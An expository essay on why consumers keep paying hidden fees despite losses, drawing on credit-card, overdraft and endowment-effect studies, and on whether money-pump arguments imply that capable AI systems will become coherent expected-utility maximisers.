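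Competition is one possible reason people don't get money-pumped, and it works even where they never notice anything wrong. Laibson and Yariv's theorem is about preferences that change over time, so it doesn't directly cover the fruit trader with circular tastes, but much the same reasoning seems to apply. If apples, pears and quinces cost the same and rival stalls will swap them for free, the trader can keep trading in circles and lose only time. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because plenty of people deal repeatedly with a single firm and still don't get pumped in this strict sense.

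Another possibility is that nobody makes the offers. To pump Naif, the trader had to know her preferences well enough to set both offers at the lowest level she would accept, reach her on the right days and keep rivals away. He gained less than 6 per cent of what she owned. A printer company that charges ten cents a page doesn't need to know any of this about its customers. Because firms have many easier ways to earn money from mistakes, I expect few to look for circular tastes, though this is hard to test.

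In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead preferred a different explanation for why people aren't offered money pumps: they don't act on their preferences as rigidly as the money-pump argument assumes. When people see that they are about to be pumped, they either change their preferences or stop acting on some of them. Beckstead concluded that money pumps are not a practical danger for humans.

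The four experiments that Arkes and colleagues found mostly support this. They used pairs of bets such as these:

- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1;
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first but put a higher price on the second. Someone like this who prices them at $3 and $5 can be led to buy the second bet for $5, swap it for the first, and sell that for $3, which leaves them $2 poorer and with no bet.

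When experimenters carried out such trades, people learned quickly. In one experiment, the share of choices showing a preference reversal fell from a third to less than 5 per cent after nine rounds. In another, reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third experiment, the trades cut the average cost of a reversal by 39 per cent, but people reversed their preferences as often as before.

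People's behaviour is less predictable when nobody is taking their money. Arkes and colleagues cite several experiments in which preference reversals became rarer with repetition, but also one with real money in which they did not decline over six rounds. In another experiment, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

Of the three reasons, the direct evidence is therefore strongest for refusal, at least for pumps that cycle quickly. Somebody who buys, swaps and sells the two bets in the example above can easily see how they lost $2. Naif's losses are harder to spot because neither of her trades looks bad on the day. To find out that she has been pumped, she would have to remember both trades and compare what she eats on Wednesday with what she owned on Monday. Competition and the shortage of clever traders probably do more than refusal to limit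 losses spread out like hers.

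## Why do losses neither teach consumers nor drive them out?

In the laboratory, most people who lost money by swapping bets changed their behaviour within a few rounds. Customers also learn from late fees and overdraft charges, but they forget much of what they learn and apply little of it to other fees. Their losses are rarely large enough to push them out of the market.

### How card holders learn and forget

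Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, followed about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank from 2002 to 2004. The bank charged $30 or $35 for paying late or exceeding the credit limit, and 3 per cent (at least $5) for withdrawing cash with the card. These fees came to about $14 a month on a new account and fell by about 75 per cent over the account's first four years.

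| Accounts paying the fee in a given month | New account | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash withdrawal | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Exceeding the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

The fall in late fees doesn't seem to be the result of people opening a card when they are short of money and recovering later. Credit scores hardly changed as accounts aged, and late fees fell just as steeply among people who were using less than half of their available credit. Reduced card use doesn't appear to explain the fall either, since somebody who had paid a fee in each of the past six months was only 2 per cent less likely to use the card the next month.

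Much of what people learned was temporary. Customers who had paid a late fee last month were about 40 per cent less likely than average to pay one this month, but after a year the difference had almost vanished. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect of paying a fee fades by 10 to 20 per cent a month, which would leave between 7 and 28 per cent of it after a year. They compare these customers to a driver who slows down for a few weeks after a speeding ticket.

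High-income customers learned more than twice as fast as low-income customers. The effect of a recent fee also lasted longer for them, taking nearly six months to fade by half, compared with a little over two months for the low-income group. As a result, the people least able to afford the fees kept paying them for longer.

Agarwal and colleagues treat learning and forgetting as the most plausible explanation, but not a proven one, because the bank's records show what people paid but not what they knew, and nobody assigned fees at random.

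### Setting up an automatic payment

*How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) covers about 243,000 British credit cards opened in 2013 and 2014. The share of cards charged a late fee again fell as the cards aged, from 6 per cent in the first month to 2.5 per cent by the 23rd.

The whole decline came from people who set up an automatic payment after opening the card, often just after a late fee. Their chance of paying late fell from about 18 per cent a month to almost nothing. Almost two-thirds of cards stayed on manual payment throughout, and their chance of a late payment stayed at about 7 per cent a month. Among people who had paid one late fee and still paid manually, the chance stayed at about 20 per cent a month. About three-quarters of those who paid a second fee continued to pay manually.

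Lack of money doesn't seem to explain this. The people who kept paying by hand repaid more each month than those who switched (£260 versus £185) and used less of their credit limit. But they tended to live in poorer areas with fewer educated residents.

In the first version of their paper, Gathergood and colleagues concluded that consumers did not learn to avoid late fees. Referees objected that setting up an automatic payment could itself be a form of learning, which seems right. Customers who set one up are probably as forgetful as before, but they no longer pay £12 each time they forget.

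Automatic payments may also cost people more in interest. Most covered only the minimum the bank required, and after people switched to them, the average share of the balance they repaid each month fell from about 55 to 28 per cent. Gathergood and colleagues caution that the switch may not have caused the fall.

The American records date from before automatic card payments were common, so those customers presumably had to rely more on memory. The two studies may describe the same kind of person, who remembered the due date in 2002 and set up automatic payments in 2013.

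### A reminder with no information in it

Some people know about overdraft fees but still pay them because they aren't thinking about them. *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (Stango and Zinman, 2011) uses records from a market research firm that paid Americans for access to their bank accounts and occasionally invited them to take online surveys. Some surveys asked about overdrafts, but none told people the terms of their own account. The firm did not announce the topics in advance, so people could not seek out the surveys that mentioned overdrafts.

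Stango and Zinman found that when people answered survey questions about overdrafts, their chance of paying an overdraft fee that month fell by 3.7 percentage points, from a base of 30 per cent. Each such survey in the previous two years lowered the chance by another 1.7 points, so the effect lasted far longer than that of the Turkish bank's text messages. But they found no clear effect on the total amount people paid in fees.

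The surveys most affected people with less education and less confidence in their financial knowledge. People avoided the fees mainly by using their debit cards less and cancelling automatic withdrawals, rather than keeping more money in the account. This is almost the opposite of what worked for the British card holders. An automatic payment prevents late fees on a credit card, but it can empty a current account at a bad moment. That was very rare in the British data but may be more common among people who often overdraw.

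### When the bill gives nothing away

People also learn slowly when their bills do not show them their mistake. The marketing professor Sridhar Narayanan studied telephone customers who could pay either a fixed monthly price or a price based on use (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2007). Customers who paid by use received itemised bills and found out much faster whether they had chosen the right plan. Those on fixed plans also tended to switch eventually if it saved them money, but Narayanan said they learned "very slowly". Gym members and streaming subscribers are in the same position as the customers on fixed plans, since they pay the same amount whether or not they use the service.

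Grubb and Osborne (2015), in *Cellular Service Demand*, used bills from 2002 to 2004 to estimate that underestimating how much their calling varied cost mobile-phone customers an average of $76 a year. These customers also didn't keep track of the minutes they had used.

Grubb and Osborne estimate that if American carriers had texted customers when their included minutes for the month ran out, as they later agreed to do, and had adjusted their prices in response, the average customer in 2002–2004 would have been $33 a year worse off. The alerts would have corrected customers' inattention to their past calls but not their overconfidence about future ones. If customers had not been overconfident, the alerts would have made little difference.

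### How much learning a hidden fee can survive

Even if all customers eventually learn to avoid a fee, it can pay firms to keep hiding it. Gabaix and Laibson extend their shrouding model to a customer who faces the same fee many times. As before, α is the share of customers who start out naive, p̄ is the highest fee a firm can charge, and e is the cost of avoiding it once. A naive customer pays the fee M times before learning, then avoids it A times. A sophisticated customer faces it S times. Firms can keep hiding the fee if

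α > (e / p̄) × max(S, M + A) / M

Suppose a bank can charge $20 for a missed deadline, and meeting the deadline takes $2 worth of effort. Naive customers miss the first three deadlines and meet the next nine, while sophisticated customers meet all 12. Banks keep hiding the fee if the share of customers who start out naive is above (2/20) × (12/3) = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

The bank earns 3 × $20 = $60 from each naive customer and nothing from the sophisticated ones. If it cut the fee to $2, nobody would gain by avoiding it, and every customer would pay it 12 times, or $24 each. When 40 per cent of customers are naive, the high fee also brings in an average of $24 per customer.

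| Times a naive customer pays, out of 12 | Income from each naive customer | Share who must start out naive |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (never learns) | $240 | more than 10% |
| 6 | $120 | more than 20% |
| 3 | $60 | more than 40% |
| 2 | $40 | more than 60% |
| 1 | $20 | hiding cannot survive |

Learning therefore limits the practice. In this example, a bank would gain nothing by hiding a fee that everyone learned to avoid after paying it once. But an honest rival still struggles when learning takes three payments. If 70 per cent of customers start out naive, competition lowers the price of the account by 0.7 × $60 = $42. A customer whom the rival warned on the first day could stay with the old bank, go to $24 of trouble to meet all the deadlines, and keep the $42 discount.

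The model leaves out forgetting, which could keep even quick learners paying. Suppose customers learn after a single payment, meet the next three deadlines, and then forget. Over 12 deadlines they pay three times, so the bank earns the same $60 as from customers who learned slowly and remembered.

### Where new naive customers come from

Gabaix and Laibson give three reasons why hidden fees might last, including that customers forget and that new ones keep arriving. In the American credit-card sample, almost a third of accounts were less than a year old and only 8 per cent were more than five years old, so most of the bank's customers were still at a stage when fees are common.

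They think the most important reason is that firms keep inventing new things to hide. They expect a fee to start out hidden and expensive, then become cheaper and easier to see as more people learn about it. By then, firms may have introduced another hidden fee.

Credit-card records suggest that customers who learn about one fee mostly don't become wary of fees in general. Paying one type of fee reduced the chance of paying a different type the next month by only 4 to 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent or more for the same type. People seem to have learned to watch the due date without learning to watch the credit limit. A firm introducing a new charge can therefore profit nearly as much from someone who has just paid a late fee as from someone who has never paid one.

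People apply what they learn from paying late on one card to another card. In Britain, many people who paid late on one of their two cards set up automatic payments on the other in the following months. However, a quarter of them had also paid late on the second card in the same month, so some may have learned from that late payment instead.

During the 2000s, American banks came to rely less on monthly account charges and more on overdraft fees. By the end of the decade, according to research that Stango and Zinman cite, overdraft fees made up about three-quarters of what banks earned from service charges on deposit accounts. The fee for exceeding a credit card's limit has almost disappeared in the United States, as the life cycle would predict, but this happened after Congress required banks to get customers' consent in advance, so learning probably explains little of the decline. Gathergood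 and colleagues report that late fees, which the law limited but didn't make optional, still brought in about $600 million a month.

### Traders who lost a bias

Some people learn much more than how to avoid a particular fee. The best evidence comes from the economist John List's research on the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more just because one owns it. For *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?* (2003), List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. The two were worth about the same, so about half the people should have received the one they liked less and accepted the swap.

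About 45 per cent of professional dealers swapped, compared with 23 per cent of ordinary visitors. Among the visitors, 47 per cent of those who usually made at least six trades a month swapped, compared with 7 per cent of the rest.

People who don't grow attached to things may trade more. List tested this possibility and concluded that trading experience itself did much to eliminate the endowment effect. He found a similar pattern among souvenir pin collectors.

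The dealers also applied what they had learned to other goods. In *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory* (2004), List ran a similar experiment with mugs and chocolate bars at a card market. Inexperienced people tended to keep whatever they had been given, while experienced traders behaved much as if they had no attachment to it. This is evidence against the view that people learn only about the exact goods they lost money on.

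The difference may lie in how similar the tasks are. Swapping a mug is much like swapping a card, whereas staying under a credit limit takes different precautions from paying on time. Dealers also get a lot of practice, and their income depends on being willing to part with their stock. A household that buys a television every eight years gets much less practice at judging warranties. Experienced payday borrowers, who predicted their own reborrowing fairly well, are closer to the dealers in how much practice they get. List's experiments don't show whether the dealers were better than other people at avoiding overdraft fees.

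It's also unclear how trading removes the bias. Dealers may have learned from deals they regretted refusing, or may now see any object they are handed as something to trade. Either could happen without anyone exploiting them.

### Losses too small to ruin anyone

Customers who do not learn typically lose far too little money to stop mattering to the market. In the American credit-card study, the average account cost its holder about $120 to $140 a year in fees and $226 in extra interest, mostly because the bank raised the interest rate after a fee. The average card holder's income was $57,121.

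| Source of the loss | Average cost a year | Share of an income of $57,121 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and extra interest on one credit card | about $350 | 0.6% |
| Overdraft fees on one bank account | about $150 | 0.3% |
| Overconfidence about phone use | $76 | 0.1% |

The first two rows overstate the cost of mistakes, because people sometimes have good reasons to pay a fee. But some people lose much more than the averages suggest. Card holders in the study had nearly five cards each, and a few rich people raised the average income. Someone who earned $20,000 and lost twice the average amount on one card would lose 3.5 per cent of their income. A payday borrower who renewed a $300 loan every two weeks for a year would pay $1,170 in fees, nearly 6 per cent of the same income.

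These sums can seriously harm a poor household, and some borrowers go bankrupt. But bankrupt consumers don't leave the economy as failed firms do. They still earn wages and need a phone and a bank account, so they can make the same mistakes again.

Sellers usually have good reason to keep their customers solvent. In the credit-card study, the average statement balance was $1,735. If a customer who owed that much stopped paying, the bank could lose as much as it earns from five years of fees and extra interest at the average rate. A bank's customer gets paid again next month, so the bank can earn more by taking a little each time. The trader in Laibson's example, by contrast, wanted as much of Naif's food as possible because Naif would have no more to trade after Wednesday.

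Small fees have another advantage for the seller. Gabaix and Laibson expect people to learn faster when a mistake costs more, and to forget more easily when it costs little. Suppose customers catch on to a $20 fee after three payments but to a $10 fee only after eight. The smaller fee then earns the bank $80 from each naive customer instead of $60. Losses that are too small to ruin people may therefore last because they are also too small for people to learn from.

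### How investors can lose everything

The older view, that people who make mistakes lose their money to those who don't, has more support in financial markets, where people can stake everything they own on a belief. Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) showed that among equally patient investors, those who predict accurately eventually hold all the wealth. Blume and Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) proved related results.

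In a simple version, two investors bet against each other on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One knows the coin is fair, and the other believes it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each divides their stake between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe in, which is the best plan for someone with logarithmic preferences like Naif's. The ratio of the mistaken investor's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each head and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each tail.

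A head and a tail together multiply the mistaken investor's relative wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. After 50 heads and 50 tails, 13 per cent of it is left.

The general result does not depend on logarithmic preferences. Investors in these models can trade claims that pay out only if events take a particular course. They buy few claims on a course they consider very unlikely, and sell those they have to people who think it more likely. Over a long enough time, events take a course that the mistaken investor thought far less likely than the accurate one did. The mistaken investor has by then sold nearly all the claims that pay out, and has little left to live on.

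This result needs several conditions:

- Investors can bet on every possible event and can sell claims to all their future income, which economists call having complete markets.
- They are equally patient.
- The economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, neither growing forever nor shrinking to nothing.
- At least one investor has more accurate beliefs than the mistaken one.

Losses can also take a very long time to drive out a biased investor. With one toss a month, the investor who believes the chance of heads is 60 per cent loses half of their relative wealth in just under three years. One who believes it is 51 per cent would take about 289 years.

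Prices become more accurate because the mistaken investor has less and less money to influence them with, not because the market corrects anyone's beliefs. Both investors have coherent preferences throughout, and the one who loses everything does so because of a mistaken belief about the coin.

### Mistaken investors who survive

Patience can outweigh accuracy. For each investor, let δ be the weight they give to the next period relative to this one, and let I measure how far their beliefs are from the truth. If qₛ is the true probability of outcome s and bₛ is the probability they believe in, then

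I = Σ qₛ ln(qₛ / bₛ)

In Blume and Easley's complete markets, the investors who survive are those with the highest value of

ln δ − I

The investor who believes the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time has an I of about 0.020, and the accurate investor has an I of zero. If the mistaken investor has a δ of 0.98 and the accurate one a δ of 0.95, their scores are about −0.041 and −0.051. The mistaken investor saves so much more that they end up with nearly all the wealth and drive out the accurate investor.

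Taking too much risk can also pay off. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), by Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues, models investors who underestimate how risky an asset is. They buy more of it, and because risky assets tend to earn higher returns, their wealth can grow faster than that of more careful investors. The model assumes that their trades do not affect prices, which becomes less plausible as they get richer.

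Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, investors with less accurate beliefs can survive even if everyone is equally patient. For instance, someone who is too optimistic about an investment may save more as a result, and the extra saving can make up for the bad bets.

The most relevant exception for consumers concerns wages. With complete markets, mistaken investors can sell claims to all their future earnings and lose those too. In practice, lenders won't advance anyone a lifetime's pay, and bankruptcy law protects much of what people earn later. Dan Cao's *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity* (2018) models this kind of limit. People in the model can't pledge their future non-financial income, so those with wrong beliefs always survive, whatever happens to their investments. In one of Cao's examples, overoptimistic investors grow richer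 by speculating.

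## Why would exploitation be expected to make an AI coherent?

Consumers can pay avoidable fees for years without learning to avoid them or running out of money. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI systems to respond to losses differently. They argue that an AI with incoherent preferences is open to money pumps, and that a capable AI would not leave itself open to them, so it will act as if it maximises expected utility. If they are right, we can predict this about capable AI systems before anyone builds them.

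### From taxi rides to expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008), which predicted that AI systems would try to approximate "rational economic behavior". A talk based on the paper, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains why. An agent with circular preferences, like the fruit trader, uses up its resources without becoming better off. Rivals have an incentive to find such faults and profit from them, so Omohundro expects markets to make the agents in them more rational, and natural selection to do the same for animals.

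Omohundro also noted that this pressure is limited, because rivals can punish only the faults they are currently exploiting. An AI that can rewrite itself would go further, looking for every way it could be exploited, including ways nobody had tried, and removing the faults it could fix without using too many resources. In this version, the AI's foresight matters more than its actual losses, so evidence about whether anybody learns from losses tests only part of the argument.

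The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an argument that relies less on foresight. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. After three $50 taxi rides, the traveller is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. An AI could stop doing this without knowing any decision theory, as long as it or its programmers noticed the waste. Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to at least look coherent to people, because it could easily find and remove any wasteful fault that humans could predict.

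Inconsistent choices can lead to losses even when no one exploits them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more people with the same money. To avoid this, he has to act roughly as if he put a consistent price on a life.

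The argument also covers faults that are harder to spot than circular tastes. The Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, involves two choices like these:

- $1 million for certain, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million;
- a 10 per cent chance of $1 million, or a 9 per cent chance of $5 million.

Most people take the certain million in the first case and the 9 per cent chance in the second, but nobody who maximises expected utility would do both. If $1 million has utility u, $5 million has utility v, and winning nothing has utility zero, then the first choice means that u > 0.9v. The second means that 0.09v > 0.1u, so u < 0.9v, which contradicts the first.

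Arbital turns this into a money pump. Two ten-sided dice give a number from 00 to 99. If a switch is set to A, the player wins $1 million on any number from 90 up. If it is set to B, they win $5 million on any number from 91 up. The player pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. The first die then shows the tens digit. If it is a 9, A now gives a certain $1 million and B a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Whatever the dice show, the player ends up a penny or two poorer than if they had left the switch alone. But the pump needs a naive player, because somebody who foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first, as a sophisticated version of Naif would have refused Monday's trade.

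### Four axioms and three premises

A mathematical theorem connects coherence with expected utility. It applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
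- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that it gets the same thing otherwise.

The Allais choices break independence. An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it chose the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) U(sₐ)

Here Cr(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s, U(sₐ) is how much the agent values the outcome of *a* in that state, and the sum covers every possible state. The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this.

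The philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least roughly as capable as people. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides it into three premises, using "exploitable" to mean open to a money pump:

- **Exploitability:** an agent that breaks any of the four axioms is open to a money pump.
- **Avoidance:** AGI will not be open to money pumps.
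- **Informativeness:** knowing that AGI will act as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three, but thinks that something weaker can replace each of them.

Exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C for the sake of A. This agent would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, and the same to remove a one-in-a-million risk. That may be a bad bargain, but the agent gets some safety for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

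Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, objects to the case for completeness. Someone with job offers in Paris and Rome may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the Paris salary rises by $1,000. If they had been exactly indifferent, they would now prefer the better-paid Paris job, so their preferences have a gap. They might swap the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then swap the Rome job for the original Paris offer, and lose $1,000 for nothing. But they can prevent this by never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down. This rule doesn't go against any of their preferences, since they never preferred the original Paris offer to Rome. Thornley hopes to use such gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down.

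John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better by filling them. They picture such an agent as two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but the first likes anchovy least of the three and the second likes it most. The first vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up that veto with a suitable probability, they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument has gaps. It assumes, for instance, that the two people agree about which offers are likely. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against their conclusion. Even if Wentworth and Lorell are right, the agent changes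 to get more of what it wants, without anyone having to exploit it.

### Would a capable AI avoid money pumps?

The Avoidance premise makes this a claim about exploitation rather than about logic. The case for it is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, keep the best ones, and use AI to improve the next generation. If being vulnerable to money pumps makes a system less competent, this process should remove the weakness. Bales accepts that the process would tend to reduce the weakness, but doubts that it would eliminate it.

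Companies are under strong pressure to decide well, yet many boards vote by simple majority, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose directors Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's ranking can be consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Bales infers that being open to money pumps either costs boards little or comes with benefits that outweigh the cost. The comparison with AI is loose, partly because directors can remember last month's vote and refuse to reopen the question. Still, a firm skilled at exploiting its customers' mistakes may itself have incoherent preferences.

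Greater intelligence may even make coherence harder. Bales cites research suggesting that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. An agent that notices more differences between situations can have more complicated preferences, which can conflict in more ways. He treats this and the example of company boards as only suggestive.

Bales's main argument weighs the benefits of being immune to money pumps against the drawbacks. An agent loses nothing from a money pump that nobody operates. To profit from an AI's circular preferences about some rare mineral, somebody would have to know about those preferences, want to exploit them, and have the mineral to trade. Naif's trader needed much the same knowledge and access, and people seldom seem to meet such traders. AI systems might meet them more often. Bales leaves open whether an adversary with an AI's code would find the AI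 easier to exploit than a person.

Immunity to money pumps also doesn't protect an agent from most of the ways people take advantage of one another. Fraudsters lie, better-informed investors profit from worse-informed ones, and powerful countries make threats. All of these work on agents with perfectly coherent preferences. In the town where 70 per cent of hotel guests were naive, a coherent AI that booked the $86 room without knowing about the $20 parking fee would pay $106, like any other naive guest. So someone who wants an AI's money can exploit faults in its beliefs even if its preferences are coherent.

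Bales identifies three costs of becoming immune:

- Developers could use the same effort to make the AI better at something else, such as understanding financial markets.
- Maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any real system could manage, unless it describes the world very coarsely.
- An AI with circular preferences may not want a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a coherent successor has to lack at least one of those preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C. It will then pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI sees as paying for something worse.

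The argument from these costs seems weaker than the argument from the limited benefits. Bales grants that developers with enough resources could improve an AI's preferences and its other skills together, and that an AI could approximate expected utility with fewer resources than it would need to maximise it exactly. The last cost arises only when an AI shapes its own successor. Stopping an AI from paying for circular taxi rides should also take little effort. The costs are a stronger objection to the idea that developers would look for every possible fault, including faults that never cause the AI to lose anything.

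Bales ends up accepting that AGI will be pushed towards approximating an agent immune to money pumps. The push should be stronger in situations the AI often encounters, and stronger still where it runs a serious risk of being exploited. The approximation need not be close. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's view, since Arbital also allows that an AI might keep a fault that does it no harm. Arbital also mentions that developers might produce a powerful but incoherent AI by running fixed algorithms on a lot of computing power, if they also prevented the AI from modifying itself.

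### Coherence as a pressure

Even if an AI did become coherent, we could infer little from that alone about what it would do. Somebody who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may want a different food at each hour of the day. An observer with enough freedom in assigning values to an agent can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. Bales rejects informativeness for this reason, and the AI researcher Rohin Shah had made the same point earlier.

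Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees that an observer can always find some set of preferences that fits the agent's behavior, but argues that the agent's actual preferences are what matter. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying their time in the car. The other wants to go out, but one partner insists on the mountains and the other on the sea. Both couples behave the same way, but only the second has a reason to do something different.

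In one of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys someone a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The customer now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes that they can't attend. The assistant might have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants a good membership at a low price, and has weighed the two differently at each step, then it is giving money away by its own standards and has a reason to change.

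According to Grace, incoherence can lead to change in three ways. An agent may reform itself, its makers may design or select a more coherent version, or coherent agents may outcompete it. Consumers can learn, which is like reforming themselves, or go broke, which is like being outcompeted, but neither does much to stop hidden fees. Design and selection have no close equivalent, because nobody designs consumers or replaces them with more coherent ones. This is an important reason to think AI systems might respond differently to exploitation.

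Grace does not claim that the pressure is strong. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have sometimes learned quickly what took humans that long. She expects a more coherent agent to waste less and so pursue its goals more effectively, which is why the question matters to people who worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. *AI prediction case study 5* objected even earlier that the theorem about expected utility does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational.

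### When does a loss change the agent?

In a page written mainly by Grace, AI Impacts suggests that something like four conditions must hold before incoherence leads an agent to change. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, the likely loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize, the loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. Consumers rarely meet all four conditions.

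A gym member can detect the overpayment by dividing the monthly fee by the number of visits. The inconsistency behind it is harder to see, because a plan to exercise twice a week seems sensible when the member makes it, and so does staying at home on a wet evening. The member would notice a pattern only by comparing many plans with many evenings. A bank customer can find an overdraft fee on the next statement, but they had overlooked that charge, and there may be nothing wrong with their preferences.

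The losses matter, but not always enough to become a priority. Full-price gym members whom DellaVigna and Malmendier could follow for several years lost an average of $614, a little at a time. Overdraft fees average about $150 a year per account. Someone with a job and a family might reasonably have more urgent problems.

Whether a loss motivates people to become more consistent depends on how they explain it. A member who realises they have been paying $17 a visit can cancel, but can also resolve to go more often, which would make the membership good value if they kept to it. A naive member will believe that resolution every month. Bank customers are less likely to explain away an overdraft fee, since hardly anyone thinks it was worth paying. AI Impacts raises the stranger possibility that an agent with circular preferences might decide the loss was fine. Since it liked every trade, it might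 conclude that paying three pennies for the apple it started with was a good deal.

The last condition is the hardest for people to meet, but they can change their circumstances instead. A gym member can't decide to stop being present-biased, but they can cancel the contract or arrange to meet a friend at the gym so that staying at home becomes embarrassing. The British card holders who set up automatic payments stopped paying late fees, though they were probably as forgetful as before.

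An AI could meet these conditions more easily in some respects. It can read every statement, and a loss of one cent per purchase matters to a company whose AI makes millions of purchases. Its developers can also retrain it, and AI Impacts notes that similar conditions could apply to anyone with power over an agent, such as its makers. The fault may still be hard to detect, because an AI's preferences may not be well defined or easy to inspect.

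AI developers may also find it cheaper to work around a problem than to fix it, as the card holders did. A company whose AI keeps paying for circular taxi rides could forbid it to book more than one ride an hour, which would stop most of the losses but leave the circular preferences unchanged. Competition among traders can also stop most of an agent's losses while leaving its preferences inconsistent, without anyone imposing a rule.

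### Which consumer mistakes are incoherent?

Most of the mistakes that firms profit from do not involve incoherent preferences at all.

| Consumer's mistake | What goes wrong | Could a coherent agent do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking a ticket fee or an overdraft charge | False belief about a price, or inattention | Yes |
| Overestimating how often televisions break | False belief about a probability | Yes |
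| Forgetting to cancel a subscription | Inattention | Yes |
| Underestimating how much one's phone use varies | False belief about one's own behaviour | Yes |
| Planning to go to the gym and then putting it off | Preferences that change over time, and a false belief about them | Not if its preferences are consistent over time |
| Taking out more payday loans than one would like, but foreseeing it | Preferences that change over time | Not if its preferences are consistent over time |
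| Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on the other | Conflicting preferences between the same options | No |

Present bias is hard to classify because a present-biased person can satisfy all four axioms on any given day. Naif ranks her meal plans consistently on Monday, and again on Tuesday, but the two rankings differ. Her preferences are incoherent only if we expect one ranking to last all week. The gym case may not involve present bias, because DellaVigna and Malmendier could not rule out that members were just too optimistic about how efficiently they would get things done. A coherent agent could make that mistake too.

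People overvalue warranties mostly because they have false beliefs about how often products fail. Telling them the true failure rate removed most of the overvaluation. The rest might reflect the value of convenience, or people might have given a small probability too much weight even when they knew it, which would violate the independence axiom.

The visitors to List's sports-card show may also have broken an axiom. Many inexperienced visitors refused to swap whichever collectible they had been given for the other. The agents in *Why Not Subagents?* similarly turn down a swap in either direction, because their preferences are incomplete. Such people lose by missing trades they would have liked, so nobody else needs to profit from them. Trading experience reduced this reluctance, which is some of the better evidence that a market can make people more coherent, though it is evidence about practice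 and missed opportunities more than about exploitation.

### What consumer evidence can prove

The persistence of hidden fees does not show that exploitation fails to make agents coherent. A bank customer who keeps paying overdraft charges may have had coherent preferences all along, leaving no incoherence for the losses to remove. It also isn't evidence for the argument when a card holder learns to pay on time, because the card holder has not become more coherent. Both cases show how well people correct their beliefs and habits when mistakes cost them money.

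They still have some bearing on the argument, because an agent has to notice a loss before the loss can change its preferences. People who overlook a $35 fee on a statement are unlikely to notice that three of their preferences are circular. This is a reason to doubt that small, scattered losses make people more coherent. It is a weaker reason for an AI that checks all its accounts, and it barely applies to Omohundro's self-improving AI, which looks for faults before they cause any losses.

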